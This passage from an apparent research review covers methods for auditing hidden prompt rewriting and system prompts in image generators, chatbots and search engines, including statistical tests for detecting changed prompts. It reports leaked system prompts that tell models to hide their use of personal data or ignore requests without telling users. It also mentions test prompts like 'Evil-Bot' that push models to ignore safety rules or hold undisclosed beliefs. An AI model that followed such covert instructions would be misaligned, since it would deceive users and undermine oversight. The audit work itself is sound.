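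The researchers base their case partly on the language model's internal workings. When they removed the system prompt, 27% of the jobs that the model had associated with men became neutral, as did 36% of those it had associated with women. The pictures shifted much less, which is a reason to judge a rewriting step by the final output.

A different system prompt could reduce skew more. For the last column of the table, the language model identified stereotypes a request might invite, then wrote a system prompt to counter them. Skew fell by 0.058 in Qwen-Image and 0.086 in SANA. But a fairness prompt written without reference to the user's request slightly increased skew when the researchers tried it on bare job titles. An instruction meant to reduce skew may therefore fail to do so or even increase it, so an auditor who has read the instruction still needs to test the product.

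The researchers also used a separate language model to expand the job titles into full descriptions. "A credit analyst" became "a young woman in her late twenties" in a black suit and white blouse, leaning over a cluttered desk in front of a city skyline at sunset. The expanded prompt also specified the words "Credit Analyst" and "QwenImage" in the corners of the picture, much like the stray words that exposed DALL·E 2's additions.

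Expansion raised Qwen-Image's skew from 0.859 to 0.940 and lowered SANA's from 0.857 to 0.848, although the second judge found a rise for both. Part of any increase may come from the test's design. The researchers used a single expanded prompt for all ten pictures of each job title, so a generator that followed an expansion describing a young woman would draw ten young women. A product that writes a new expansion for every request might describe an old man the next time a user asks for a credit analyst. Using one revised prompt r captures the variety in M(y|r) but none of the variety in R(r|x).

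### Chatbot instructions for and against the user

For chatbots, the rewriting that outsiders can read is mostly system prompts. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected the system prompts of 88 commercial products and labelled individual instructions as protecting users or working against them. They used eight categories, including honesty about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy and freedom from manipulation.

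A language model proposed the labels, six trained annotators checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as working against users only if all three experts agreed. They set aside 29 borderline passages, such as an instruction to a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation.

The paper's abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions. The final dataset contains 1,818 passages with 2,420 labels, since a passage can have several labels. Of these labels, 2,346 are protective and 74 are problematic.

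All but one of the 88 products (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, though a single sentence such as "NEVER lie or make things up" was enough to count. Only 21 products had protective instructions under all eight headings. Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one instruction that worked against users.

Several of these instructions would keep information from users. One developer told its model to work personal data into answers "without explanation" and never to reveal that it was using the data. Another told its model to ignore nonsensical requests to run an automatic action, and not to tell the user. A third ruled out all emotional topics and told the model to offer no guidance or support if the user persisted.

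Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six GitHub collections of leaked or publicly disclosed text, so their result does not show that about 40% of all AI products contain such instructions. If the 88 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points in either direction. Because they were not, the 38.6% figure could be too low, since a company with embarrassing instructions has more reason to guard them, or too high, since people who post leaks may prefer the shocking ones.

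The figure for protective instructions has a similar problem. Anthropic publishes some of its prompts and knows that outsiders will read them, and its products averaged 62.3 protective labels each, the most of any company. The 88 "products" also include successive versions of the same product, so the 37 general chatbots share only 13 names. The collection therefore counts a company many times if many of its old versions are on GitHub, and omits companies whose prompts never leaked. The percentages describe only this collection and can't be generalized to the market or to the conversations people actually have.

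Selection also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. The share of products with a problematic instruction was 67% in the first quarter of 2025, 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth. These swings may partly reflect which prompts happened to leak, since the researchers had only 84 products across 2024 and the four quarters of 2025.

Some of the text may not be genuine either. The people who run the collections told Lin and colleagues that they extract each prompt several times in separate chats. This helps detect text that a model makes up at random, but not text that it makes up the same way every time. The researchers also looked for each of the 88 products in the other five collections. They found a counterpart for 50, and in 22 cases the two texts overlapped by more than 70%. High overlap is reassuring only if neither collection copied from the other, and texts may differ just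 because the collectors saved different versions.

As with WhatsApp's help pages, the text shows what a developer asked for and not what the model did.

### What an audit should measure

An auditor of a closed product cannot read the revised prompt and has to look for the same effects in the outputs. The easiest effects to count are added attributes, such as ethnicity, clothing or mood, that the original prompt left open. An auditor who had not also tested Qwen-Image without its system prompt could have blamed the system prompt for skew that persisted after it was removed.

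A rewriter can also lose details that the user specified. To measure this, an auditor can use prompts that list specific items, such as a mask, black gloves and a red basket, and count how many appear in each picture. A single similarity score is less informative because a missing glove and an extra shopkeeper both lower it.

An auditor can detect a loss of variety only by comparing many requests. The auditor should submit the same prompt afresh each time, so that the rewriter can produce a different result, and should measure each kind of variety separately, because a rewriter that adds "diverse" to every group and warm light to every scene may widen the range of faces while making the pictures more alike in other ways.

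Omitted information is the hardest effect to find, because an incomplete answer can still read well. The auditor has to decide in advance what a complete answer would contain. For someone locked out of a WhatsApp account, that might include the option of complaining to a data protection regulator. The auditor can then compare how often the product and the reference arm mention it.

Automatic scoring makes this counting easier, but the scorer can share the rewriter's bias. Alsudais had CLIP and two other models rate how well each picture matched its prompt. On average, all three scored pictures with traditional clothing higher, although no prompt had asked for it. When Alsudais removed the country from the text, two of the three scored pictures without such clothing higher. An auditor who relied on such scores could conclude that the rewriter had improved a picture when it had added a stereotype.

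## Audit methods from search autocomplete and ranking

Researchers who study search engines have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. They query a system they cannot see inside, and the results depend on the time, place and account as well as the query. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews 62 audits of algorithms in public use, 25 of them on search. Auditors of prompt rewriting can borrow most of the experimental controls from this work. The methods for interpreting results carry over less well because revised prompts, unlike search suggestions, are usually not shown on the screen.

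### Five audit designs

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under randomly assigned names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and count the replies. Because only the name differs, a gap in replies must come from the name or from chance. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed applying audit studies to internet platforms and set out five designs.

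The most direct method is a code audit, in which researchers read the algorithm itself. Airline reservation systems provide a precedent. American Airlines owned SABRE, a system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines, and tuned its listings to favour American's flights. In 1984, US regulators ordered reservation systems to reveal their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would achieve much today, because spammers can read it too and it may not reveal how a system behaves. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, yet expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one part did, and investigators resorted to feeding in data and observing the output. Similarly, a system prompt may not reveal how a model behaves, even though companies write it in ordinary language.

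An auditor can also survey users about what they have seen, or collect their searches and results with their consent. This doesn't disturb the platform. But the auditor doesn't assign these users to conditions, so if poorer users get worse results, many things besides the algorithm could explain it. People also misremember, and they are reluctant to discuss searches about their health or money. With software that saves the pages automatically, the auditor doesn't have to rely on users' memories, but still can't tell whether the algorithm caused the difference.

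In a scraping audit, a program sends queries repeatedly and stores the answers. A journalist at The Atlantic did this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing* used hundreds of queries about sex and violence to find where each search engine's filter began and what mistakes it made.

A sock puppet audit adds experimental control by using programs that pose as users. The researcher gives their accounts different ages, locations or histories. A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid or volunteer testers. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because they feared that US computer crime law barred researchers from using a program to pose as a person but let them pay a person to do what the program would have done. They admitted that this result seemed absurd.

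A prompt auditor's choice of method depends on how they access the model and what might trigger the rewriting. A script can send thousands of prompts through an API. But if the rewriting draws on saved memories, as it can when ChatGPT searches for restaurants, the audit needs accounts with saved memories, which can belong to real people or be sock puppets.

### Telling an effect from noise

In an article about a study by DuckDuckGo, a rival that had accused Google of trapping users in a "filter bubble", Search Engine Land compared Google's results for "immigration" in an ordinary browser window and a private one. At first, only the ordinary window showed a "people also ask" box. When the search was repeated, the box appeared in the private window too, so the initial difference was not good evidence of personalisation.

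Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, developed a set of controls for this problem in 2012. They first listed reasons identical searches might return different results. Google constantly updates its index, and its data centres may hold slightly different versions. It also estimates a user's location from the IP address and runs A/B tests, changing some results to see whether people click on them more.

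The previous search can also affect the results. On a computer in Boston, the researchers searched Google for "hawaii" and immediately afterwards for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, and got pages about the chain's shops in Hawaii. They measured how long this carry-over lasted by searching for "test" and then "touring" in one browser, and only for "touring" in another. When the two searches were less than ten minutes apart, the browsers shared about seven results out of ten, because the first browser also got pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared.

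The researchers therefore waited 11 minutes between searches. Every account sent the same query at the same time to the same Google IP address, from the same block of IP addresses. They used the ordinary search page instead of Google's API because earlier work had found that search APIs sometimes return different results.

Each experiment varied one factor. To test the effect of gender, they created a "male" account, a "female" one, an "other" one and a second "female" one. The two female accounts were identical, so any difference between their results had to be baseline noise. Gender would matter only if the male account differed from a female account by more than the two female accounts differed from each other:

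effect = difference(test, control) − difference(control, duplicate control)

The researchers applied the same subtraction to 200 real Google users, each paid $2. As each user's browser ran 80 searches, two scripts with fresh accounts ran the same searches. On average across positions on the page, a user's result was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ from a script's than the two scripts' results were to differ from each other. This is a lower bound, because the users' searches had to go through an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some personalisation.

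The researchers used the invented accounts to look for causes. They ran 120 queries a day for seven days and found that only the location of the IP address and whether the user had logged in mattered. Browser, operating system, age, gender, past searches, past clicks and browsing history had no effect above the noise.

Location changed the results less than waiting a day did. Result lists from different US states differed by an average of 2.12 edits (insertions, deletions, substitutions or swaps), while lists for the same account on consecutive days differed by about 3. An auditor who searched from Massachusetts on Monday and California on Tuesday could easily have overestimated the effect of location. Providers of generative models also change their products without notice, so a prompt auditor should run the product and the reference arm at the same time.

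In the study, nine of the 22 machines that the team rented in an Amazon data centre in Virginia received British results, probably because a database had placed them in the wrong country. The 200 users received results for shops near their homes, although all their searches reached Google from the same IP address. Giving two accounts the same IP address therefore does not guarantee that the system will assign them the same location.

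The negative findings are weaker than the positive ones. Hannak and colleagues were surprised that history made no difference, and suggested that it might affect results only briefly, as in the carry-over effect. A week of invented browsing is also a poor substitute for years of real use. Similarly, a prompt auditor who finds no rewriting in new accounts has learned little about accounts with long user histories.

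### Real users and ranked lists

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, used people's real accounts while keeping a control. In the weeks around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, they recruited 187 people in the United States to install a browser extension that ran the same searches simultaneously in an ordinary window and an incognito window. The extension searched for 21 political terms, such as "Republican" and "China", and the four suggestions Google offered for each, producing pairs of results pages for 15,337 queries.

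Both windows ran on the same computer and connection at the same time, so location and time could not explain a difference between them. Their cookies, the small files through which Google recognises a user, did differ. Users who had logged in to Google saw 19.3% more personalisation than those who had not. Personalisation was also 37.6% higher on 20 January, the day of the inauguration, than on the last day of the study, four weeks later.

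The design lacked one of Hannak and colleagues' controls. Each search produced one ordinary page and one incognito page, but no second incognito page to show how much two unpersonalised pages would differ anyway, so the scores include some baseline noise. The comparison between logged-in and logged-out users is more reliable because noise should affect both groups, although people chose whether to log in. The researchers also had to trust that incognito mode withheld cookies as Google described.

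Hannak and colleagues used two measures of how much the ranked lists on each pair of pages differ. The Jaccard index is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either, so it ignores order. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring items that turns one list into the other. It accounts for order but treats a swap in first place the same as a swap in ninth.

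Robertson and colleagues preferred rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) A_d

Here A_d is the share of items the two lists have in common among their first d places, and the sum runs over every depth d. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. The researchers chose 0.938 so that the first 13 places carry 80.4% of the weight, matching their share of clicks. They defined personalisation as 1 − RBO.

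Suppose a control list reads A, B, C, D. The table compares it with four invented lists. RBO is cut off after the fourth place and rescaled so that identical lists score 1.

| List | What changed | Jaccard index | Edit distance | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | Swap at the top | 1.00 | 1 | 0.73 |
| A, B, D, C | Swap at the bottom | 1.00 | 1 | 0.92 |
| A, B, C, E | New item at the bottom | 0.60 | 1 | 0.94 |
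| E, B, C, D | New item at the top | 0.60 | 1 | 0.46 |

For the first list, A_1 is 0 because the top items differ, and every later A_d is 1. The four weights are 1, 0.938, 0.880 and 0.825, which sum to 3.643, so the score is 2.643/3.643, or 0.73. Edit distance is the same for all four lists, and the Jaccard index does not detect either swap.

In practice the measures usually agree better than this. In Robertson and colleagues' data, RBO had a correlation of 0.74 with the Jaccard index and −0.66 with edit distance. The choice of measure matters most when the suspected change is at the top of the list. If someone asks a chatbot to recommend five laptops and a hidden instruction moves the company's own model from fifth place to first, the Jaccard index remains 1.

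### Following suggestions down a tree

Search engines usually show at most ten suggestions for a query, too few to reveal a pattern. In 2019, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues introduced recursive algorithm interrogation to get round this limit. The auditor feeds the suggestions back in as new queries and maps the system's behaviour as a tree or network.

The software that accompanies their work, gitronald's *suggests*, includes an example that starts from the word "abortion". Google returned ten suggestions, and the program recorded their order. It marked one of them, "abortion" itself, as a loop. It then submitted each of the others, such as "abortion laws 2019" and "abortion pill", collected the new suggestions, and repeated this to a set depth of four. It waited about a second between searches because Google blocks faster crawlers, and the run took about 14 minutes.

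The result is a list of links, each with a source, a target, a rank and a depth. A further step removes the words that a suggestion repeats from its source, so "abortion laws 2019" becomes "laws 2019", and "georgia" appears below it. The remaining text is what the search engine added at each step, and an auditor of prompt rewriting wants the same information.

A tree of autocomplete suggestions can drift off topic. By the end of the example run, the program was searching for "cast of unplanned wedding", which it had reached through a film about abortion. Any statistics on the whole tree would have included that off-topic query.

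Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, report that the 2019 study obtained more numerous and more varied suggestions from Google than from Bing. They then used the method to look for bias, starting from the names of 55 German politicians, 35 of them men. At the first level, they also queried each name followed by each letter from a to z, which raised the maximum number of suggestions per name from 10 to 270. They followed each suggestion tree to a depth of eight and collected 21,407 suggestions from Google over two days in February 2022.

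Next they removed the politicians' names from the suggestions, which left 8,899 different phrases, and pruned branches that were no longer about the person. They cut a branch if its first suggestion no longer contained the politician's name, allowing for misspellings. For the minister Volker Wissing, Google suggested "wissing", which is also the name of a place, and everything below that suggestion was about the place. Pruning removed only 210 phrases.

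The rule did not catch every mistake. Gerd Müller, a former minister, shares a name with a better-known footballer, so suggestions about the footballer contained the right name. The researchers noticed this by reading the tree and dropped it. After they also removed phrases their software could not represent, 7,919 phrases remained.

The software turned each phrase into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and sorted the phrases into three groups, which the researchers labelled politics, locations and personal matters. For each politician they calculated the percentage of suggestions in each group. A regression then tested whether that percentage depended on gender, age, party or office. With gender alone, it has this form:

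share_i = β₀ + β₁ × woman_i + ε_i

The variable woman_i is 1 if politician i is a woman and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the average difference between women and men, and ε_i is whatever gender doesn't explain.

The group effects were small. Women had a larger share of political suggestions than men, but gender explained only 7.4% of the variation between politicians. Serving ministers also had a larger share, and holding that office explained 10.6%. The researchers reported six significant effects in all, each explaining between 7% and 11% of the variation, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.049. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.05 as significant.

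The six significant results are weaker evidence given the number of tests. The published results cover four attributes and four outcomes, or 16 tests. If none of the attributes had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The researchers also examined age and the other parties, but printed figures only for attributes with at least one significant result. Haak and Schaer do not mention correcting for multiple tests. A simple method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.003 for 16 tests. None of the six results meets it.

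The six results are also not independent of each other. Each politician's three percentages add up to 100, so if ministers have more political suggestions, they must have fewer of another kind. The finding that they have fewer personal suggestions therefore partly repeats the finding that they have more political ones.

The result for women also contradicts earlier studies, which found fewer political suggestions for women than for men. Haak and Schaer think the deeper levels of the tree may differ from the top ten suggestions. But they also included phrases of several words, where earlier studies used single words, and collected their data in two days instead of over months. With p = 0.045 for the political suggestions, chance is also a plausible explanation.

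Even a reliable difference between groups would not establish its cause. Search engines base suggestions partly on what people have searched for, and people presumably search for a serving minister's policies more often than a former minister's.

### What carries over to prompts

| Technique in search audits | Use in a prompt audit | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Read a published or leaked system prompt | The text does not show its effect on outputs |
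| Surveying users | Collect users' own prompts and outputs | Few people send the same prompt |
| Scraping | Send a fixed list of prompts by script | An API may not apply the app's rewriting |
| Sock puppet accounts | Vary one factor, such as country or a saved memory | New accounts may lack whatever triggers the rewriting |
| Crowdsourced testers | Have many people send one prompt from their own accounts | Memories and settings differ in several ways at once |
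| Duplicate control account | Send one prompt repeatedly under the same conditions to measure baseline noise | Outputs vary far more than search results |
| Simultaneous queries | Run the product and the reference arm together | A busy service may handle them differently |
| Waiting 11 minutes | Open a new chat with memory off | Saved memories do not fade |
| Ordinary and incognito windows | Compare an account with memory on and off | Both conditions may share the same rewriter |
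| Jaccard index, edit distance and RBO | Compare recommended items, or sets of details in pictures | Pictures have no ranking |
| Recursive algorithm interrogation | Feed revised prompts back in, where the product returns them | A rewriter usually returns one text, not ten |

The row on APIs reverses the original advice. Hannak and colleagues avoided Google's API because its results might differ from those on the web page that people use. A prompt auditor may seek out an API for the same reason, since it could serve as a reference arm.

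Carry-over from earlier queries can also last longer in chatbots than in search. On Google the effect faded in ten minutes, but a chatbot that stores the fact that a user is vegan may still use it a year later. Earlier messages in the same chat are also normally part of the model's input. Waiting removes neither effect, so the auditor has to start a new chat and switch off or clear the memory.

The analogy between autocomplete and prompt rewriting is weakest in what the auditor can see. In *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*, Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025) could read YouTube's suggestions for queries about four racial groups and identify the stereotypes in the wording. Someone studying an image generator usually has only the pictures. Even an auditor who knew that a rewriter was putting sunsets behind skylines could not easily tell whether it had added "at sunset",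 "golden hour" or "warm evening light", because the pictures might look much the same.

Randomness makes the inference harder. Two identical Google accounts mostly received the same results, so a single pair of pages could be informative. Two pictures from the same prompt almost never match, with or without a rewriter, so the auditor must compare how often particular features appear. This brings back the problem of many comparisons. An auditor who checks 20 features for each of ten occupations makes 200 comparisons and should expect about ten false alarms at the usual 5% threshold. The auditor can reduce false alarms by naming a few main comparisons in advance and confirming any surprises with new pictures.

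When a product returns its revised prompts, as OpenAI's image tool does for developers, an auditor can sort and count the added words directly, as autocomplete researchers do with search suggestions. Automated sorting is now fairly practical. Conference notes on snurb.info describe a comparison of Google's and Bing's suggestions for politicians that used language models to score bias. The scores shifted slightly between model versions, but the overall patterns stayed the same.

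### The claim that Google swaps search queries

Search engines have also faced allegations of hidden rewriting. In October 2023, WIRED published an opinion piece by Megan Gray, a former lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission and at DuckDuckGo. Pixel Envy's *Available Evidence Does Not Support the Claim* quotes her as writing that Google "likely alters queries billions of times a day". In her example, Google would secretly change a search for "children's clothing" to one for "NIKOLAI-brand kidswear" because the brand search made the company more money.

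The evidence was a page shown at Google's antitrust trial. Gray later said she had seen it in court for only a few seconds, according to Pixel Envy's *Some Followup on the Unfounded Claim Google Replaces Queries for Financial Gain*. The Atlantic reported that the piece appeared to have misread a chart. A critic quoted in *Google Changes Search Queries to Show More Ads*, a collection of reactions, objected that the material did not seem to concern ordinary search results and described a feature that Google had documented publicly. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for search, replied "we don't" to the allegation that Google deletes queries and substitutes more profitable ones, Search Engine Roundtable reported.

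WIRED removed the op-ed on 6 October, with a note that it did not meet the magazine's editorial standards (The Verge Today, *Wired pulled its op ed saying google changes search terms*, 2023). Many other sites had already repeated its claim.

Anyone with a browser could have tested whether Google was replacing the general search with the brand search. If it always did so, the two searches would return the same unpaid results, apart from baseline noise. An auditor could run both at the same moment from matched accounts and calculate the Jaccard index of their results, then do the same for two searches not suspected of substitution. Low overlap between the first pair would count strongly against routine substitution. High overlap would be harder to interpret, since a large brand might rank well for both searches anyway. If Google replaced only some queries, the auditor would need many repetitions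 to detect it.

A denial and a retraction don't prove that Google doesn't alter queries, and Pixel Envy's writer would not have been surprised if parts of Gray's interpretation turned out to be true. Gray still maintains that Google's search and advertising teams work together to make queries more commercial, which Google denies. Comparing result pages could not show whether this is true, because the claim is about how the company works internally.

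## Statistical tests for whether a prompt was changed

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. It helps an auditor judge whether a product differs from the reference arm by more than baseline noise. Researchers have recently applied such tests to chatbots, often to catch companies that advertise one model and quietly run a cheaper one. Auditors can adapt the tests to detect prompt rewriting, but this requires changing more than the prompts they send.

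### Setting up the test

The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the two arms behave identically. With D for the deployed product and M for the model reading the prompt unchanged, as before, the null hypothesis is

H₀: D(y|x) = M(y|x) for every prompt x in the audit

The auditor next sends each prompt to both arms many times and keeps the outputs. The auditor then chooses a test statistic, a single number that grows as the two samples become less alike. For the Seattle skyline prompt, this could be the difference in how many pictures show a sunset.

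Suppose 29 of 50 pictures from the product show a sunset, compared with 5 of 50 from the reference arm, a gap of 24. To learn how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, the auditor pools all 100 pictures, deals them at random into two piles of 50 and records the new gap. A computer can repeat this 10,000 times. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which arm a picture came from, so the real gap should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. Here most shuffles would give a gap of less than ten, and almost none would reach 24. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance.

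With several prompts, the auditor should shuffle images only within each prompt, so that skylines are exchanged with skylines and nurses with nurses. Otherwise the large differences between subjects could hide a smaller difference between the arms. With 1,000 shuffles, p-values change in steps of 0.001, which is too coarse if the significance threshold is also 0.001.

Shuffling also assumes that the outputs are independent. Some providers store an answer and reuse it for similar requests, in which case fifty outputs may contain little more information than one.

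The null hypothesis is about outputs, but the auditor wants to know whether the prompt was changed. A rewriter that added "high quality" to every request might barely affect the pictures, leaving the test almost nothing to detect. A p-value above the threshold therefore does not show that the prompt reached the model unchanged. The sample may also have been too small to detect a difference.

### Comparing whole outputs

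Counting sunsets works only if the auditor already suspects sunsets. A more general statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares outputs as a whole:

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two outputs from the reference arm, and z and z′ are two from the product. The kernel k scores how similar two outputs are, and E means the average over pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each arm and subtracts twice the average similarity between the arms. If the arms behave identically, outputs are as similar across arms as within them, and the result is zero.

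For the skylines, let k be 1 if two pictures agree on whether there is a sunset, and 0 if they disagree. The reference arm shows sunsets 10% of the time, so two of its pictures agree with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. The product shows them 58% of the time, so two of its pictures agree with probability 0.58² + 0.42² ≈ 0.513. A reference picture and a product picture agree with probability 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.436. MMD² is therefore 0.82 + 0.513 − 2 × 0.436 ≈ 0.46.

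The kernel determines which differences the auditor can find. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a kernel that compares two texts position by position and counts the matches. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, their test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against altered versions of a model. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama, Meta's openly released model, and found that 11 gave different outputs from the version Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

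Matching by position is quick but fragile, because one missing character shifts every character after it. In a later study of three models, one provider's service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test flagged it every time. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged it about 21% of the time. For an audit of rewriting, comparing meaning is usually better, by turning each output into a list of numbers as CLIP does with pictures. Gao and colleagues left image generators to future work.

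### How many outputs an audit needs

Suppose a trait, such as a smiling face, appears in 20% of reference pictures and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 35%. A standard formula gives the number of pictures needed in each arm:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.275. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution. The threshold determines z₁, which is 1.960 for a two-sided 5% test, and the desired power determines z₂, which is 0.842 for 80% power.

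The first square root is √(2 × 0.275 × 0.725) = 0.6315, and the second is √(0.16 + 0.2275) = 0.6225. The numerator is (1.960 × 0.6315 + 0.842 × 0.6225)² ≈ 3.103. Dividing by 0.15², or 0.0225, gives 137.9, so the auditor needs about 138 pictures in each arm.

If the auditor tests 50 prompts separately, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.001, which raises z₁ to 3.291. The numerator becomes (3.291 × 0.6315 + 0.842 × 0.6225)² ≈ 6.769, and the result is 300.9, or about 301 pictures per prompt in each arm. Fifty prompts in two arms would require 30,100 pictures.

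An auditor who only wants to know whether the trait has become more common overall can pool the prompts. If the shift were similar for all 50 prompts, about three pictures per prompt in each arm would be enough. But the auditor would not learn which prompts were affected, and a rise for some could cancel a fall for others.

Small effects take many more pictures to detect. A rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,094 per arm, roughly eight times as many as a rise to 35%. Rare rewriting also requires large samples. If the skyline rewriter acted on one request in twenty, it would raise the share of sunsets only from 10% to 14%, and the auditor would need about 1,035 pictures per arm.

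### Testing for a particular system prompt

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prompt Detective, a test for companies that suspect someone else is using their system prompt. The company puts the same questions, several times each, to the suspected product and to a model running the company's own prompt. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers and averages the lists for each side. The test statistic is the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The test then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the two sides. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the two averages are no more similar than the original ones.

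An auditor could use the same procedure to check a leaked system prompt, by running the leaked text on the same model through an API and comparing the answers with the product's. A significant difference would suggest that the leaked text is incomplete or out of date, or that something else in the product differs. If there is no significant difference, the leak is consistent with the product's behaviour, but a slightly different prompt might be too.

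Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted Prompt Detective to look for ideological steering over time. They collected answers to five open-ended questions before and after altering the system prompt. In one experiment, the altered prompts gave the model a religious outlook. In another, the model was instructed to believe a conspiracy theory and let it influence its answers without mentioning it. A third used a real system prompt from Grok 4. Across all models combined, the test detected 444 of 454 changes (98%) and raised five false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs (3%).

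Most of these prompts were short, and telling a model that it is a Christian who believes in the Bible is a drastic change. An instruction not to mention a regulator would affect far fewer answers, so the five questions would reveal it only if a regulator was relevant to at least one of them.

The design also detects only changes made after the first batch of answers was collected. If the company had been steering the model since launch, both batches would contain the same bias, and only a comparison with answers from the model without the steering would reveal it.

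Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms, about 18 a year for an auditor who tests every day at the 5% threshold.

Comparing averages can also miss changes in spread. If one product always gives moderate political answers and another alternates between left and right, their averages could be nearly the same. Similarly, a rewriter could make pictures more uniform without moving the average much. MMD with a suitable kernel can detect such changes.

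### Behavioural fingerprints

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) also wanted to help owners find copies of their prompts, including reworded ones. They generated 288,000 responses with four model families on eight sets of test questions. For each set, they wrote an original system prompt, a reworded copy and an unrelated prompt on the same broad subject.

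Their fingerprint consists of the average answer to each question, expressed as a list of numbers. They recommend 25 questions with three answers each. For question i, they calculate

gapᵢ = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated)

A positive gap means the suspect's answers resemble those from the original prompt more than answers from the unrelated prompt do. The subtraction corrects for the fact that any two correct answers to a factual question will be similar, whatever the system prompt.

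The method had an AUC of 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model, and an average AUC of 0.725 when they ran on different models. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a larger gap than a randomly chosen unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The choice of questions strongly affected how well the test worked. System prompts explained 43% of the variation in answers to school mathematics problems, where models can lay out their reasoning in many ways, but only 2% on a multiple-subject knowledge test. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing questions to which two different system prompts produce very different answers. This raised the AUC from 0.878 to 0.980 on knowledge-test questions held back for checking. An auditor could do the same by running a suspected instruction on an accessible model and keeping the questions whose answers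 it changes most.

Chen and colleagues count a product as a copy if more than half of the gaps are positive. Individual gaps were positive for 78.6% of copies, so a majority vote over 25 questions would catch more than 99.9% of copies if the questions were independent. But if a product's prompt were unrelated, each gap would be about as likely to be positive as negative, and the vote would raise a false alarm about half the time. Requiring 18 positive gaps out of 25 would reduce false alarms to about 2%, but would also reduce detection to about 85%.

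A single added sentence could defeat the method on short, structured answers. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, an instruction to use a formal academic tone lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547. The same instruction barely changed the AUC on the knowledge test (0.855 to 0.863). The researchers tried only four such disguises on two tasks, so others may work better.

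This failure would matter less in a test for rewriting. A change of tone can hide a copy from someone looking for resemblance, but an auditor looking for any change would treat the new tone as evidence. The auditor would still have to avoid mistaking a harmless instruction about tone for something more important.

### Adapting tests for swapped models

Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test to catch providers that secretly replace an openly released model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). The test needs fewer queries to the product than most methods. The auditor sends 100 prompts to the product once each and runs each prompt 100 times on a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then scores each answer by where its tokens rank in the trusted model's list of likely next tokens.

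The auditor then finds where the product's answer ranks among the 100 trusted ones. If both models are the same, it is equally likely to land anywhere. One answer near the top means little, but dozens near the top suggest that the product is choosing words the trusted model finds unlikely. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ[(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

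Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that rank would fall if the ranks were evenly spaced. The sum grows as the ranks bunch together.

The researchers mainly tested for swapped models, but they also tried hidden system prompts that push a model to ignore its safety rules. They varied the share of requests affected from none to all and averaged the test's power over that range. The averages were between 0.858 and 0.895 in six experiments, compared with 0.753 to 0.816 for MMD with the same number of queries to the product. But these prompts, with names such as "Evil-Bot", were meant to transform the model's behaviour, so the results provide little evidence about whether the test would detect a subtle instruction to favour the company's own laptops.

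The low query count also depends on access to the reference model's token probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based test needs these as well as samples from the two arms, while MMD needs only the samples. An auditor therefore can't run the rank-based test on a model like Claude, whose weights are not public. The test also doesn't transfer directly to image generators that don't build pictures from tokens.

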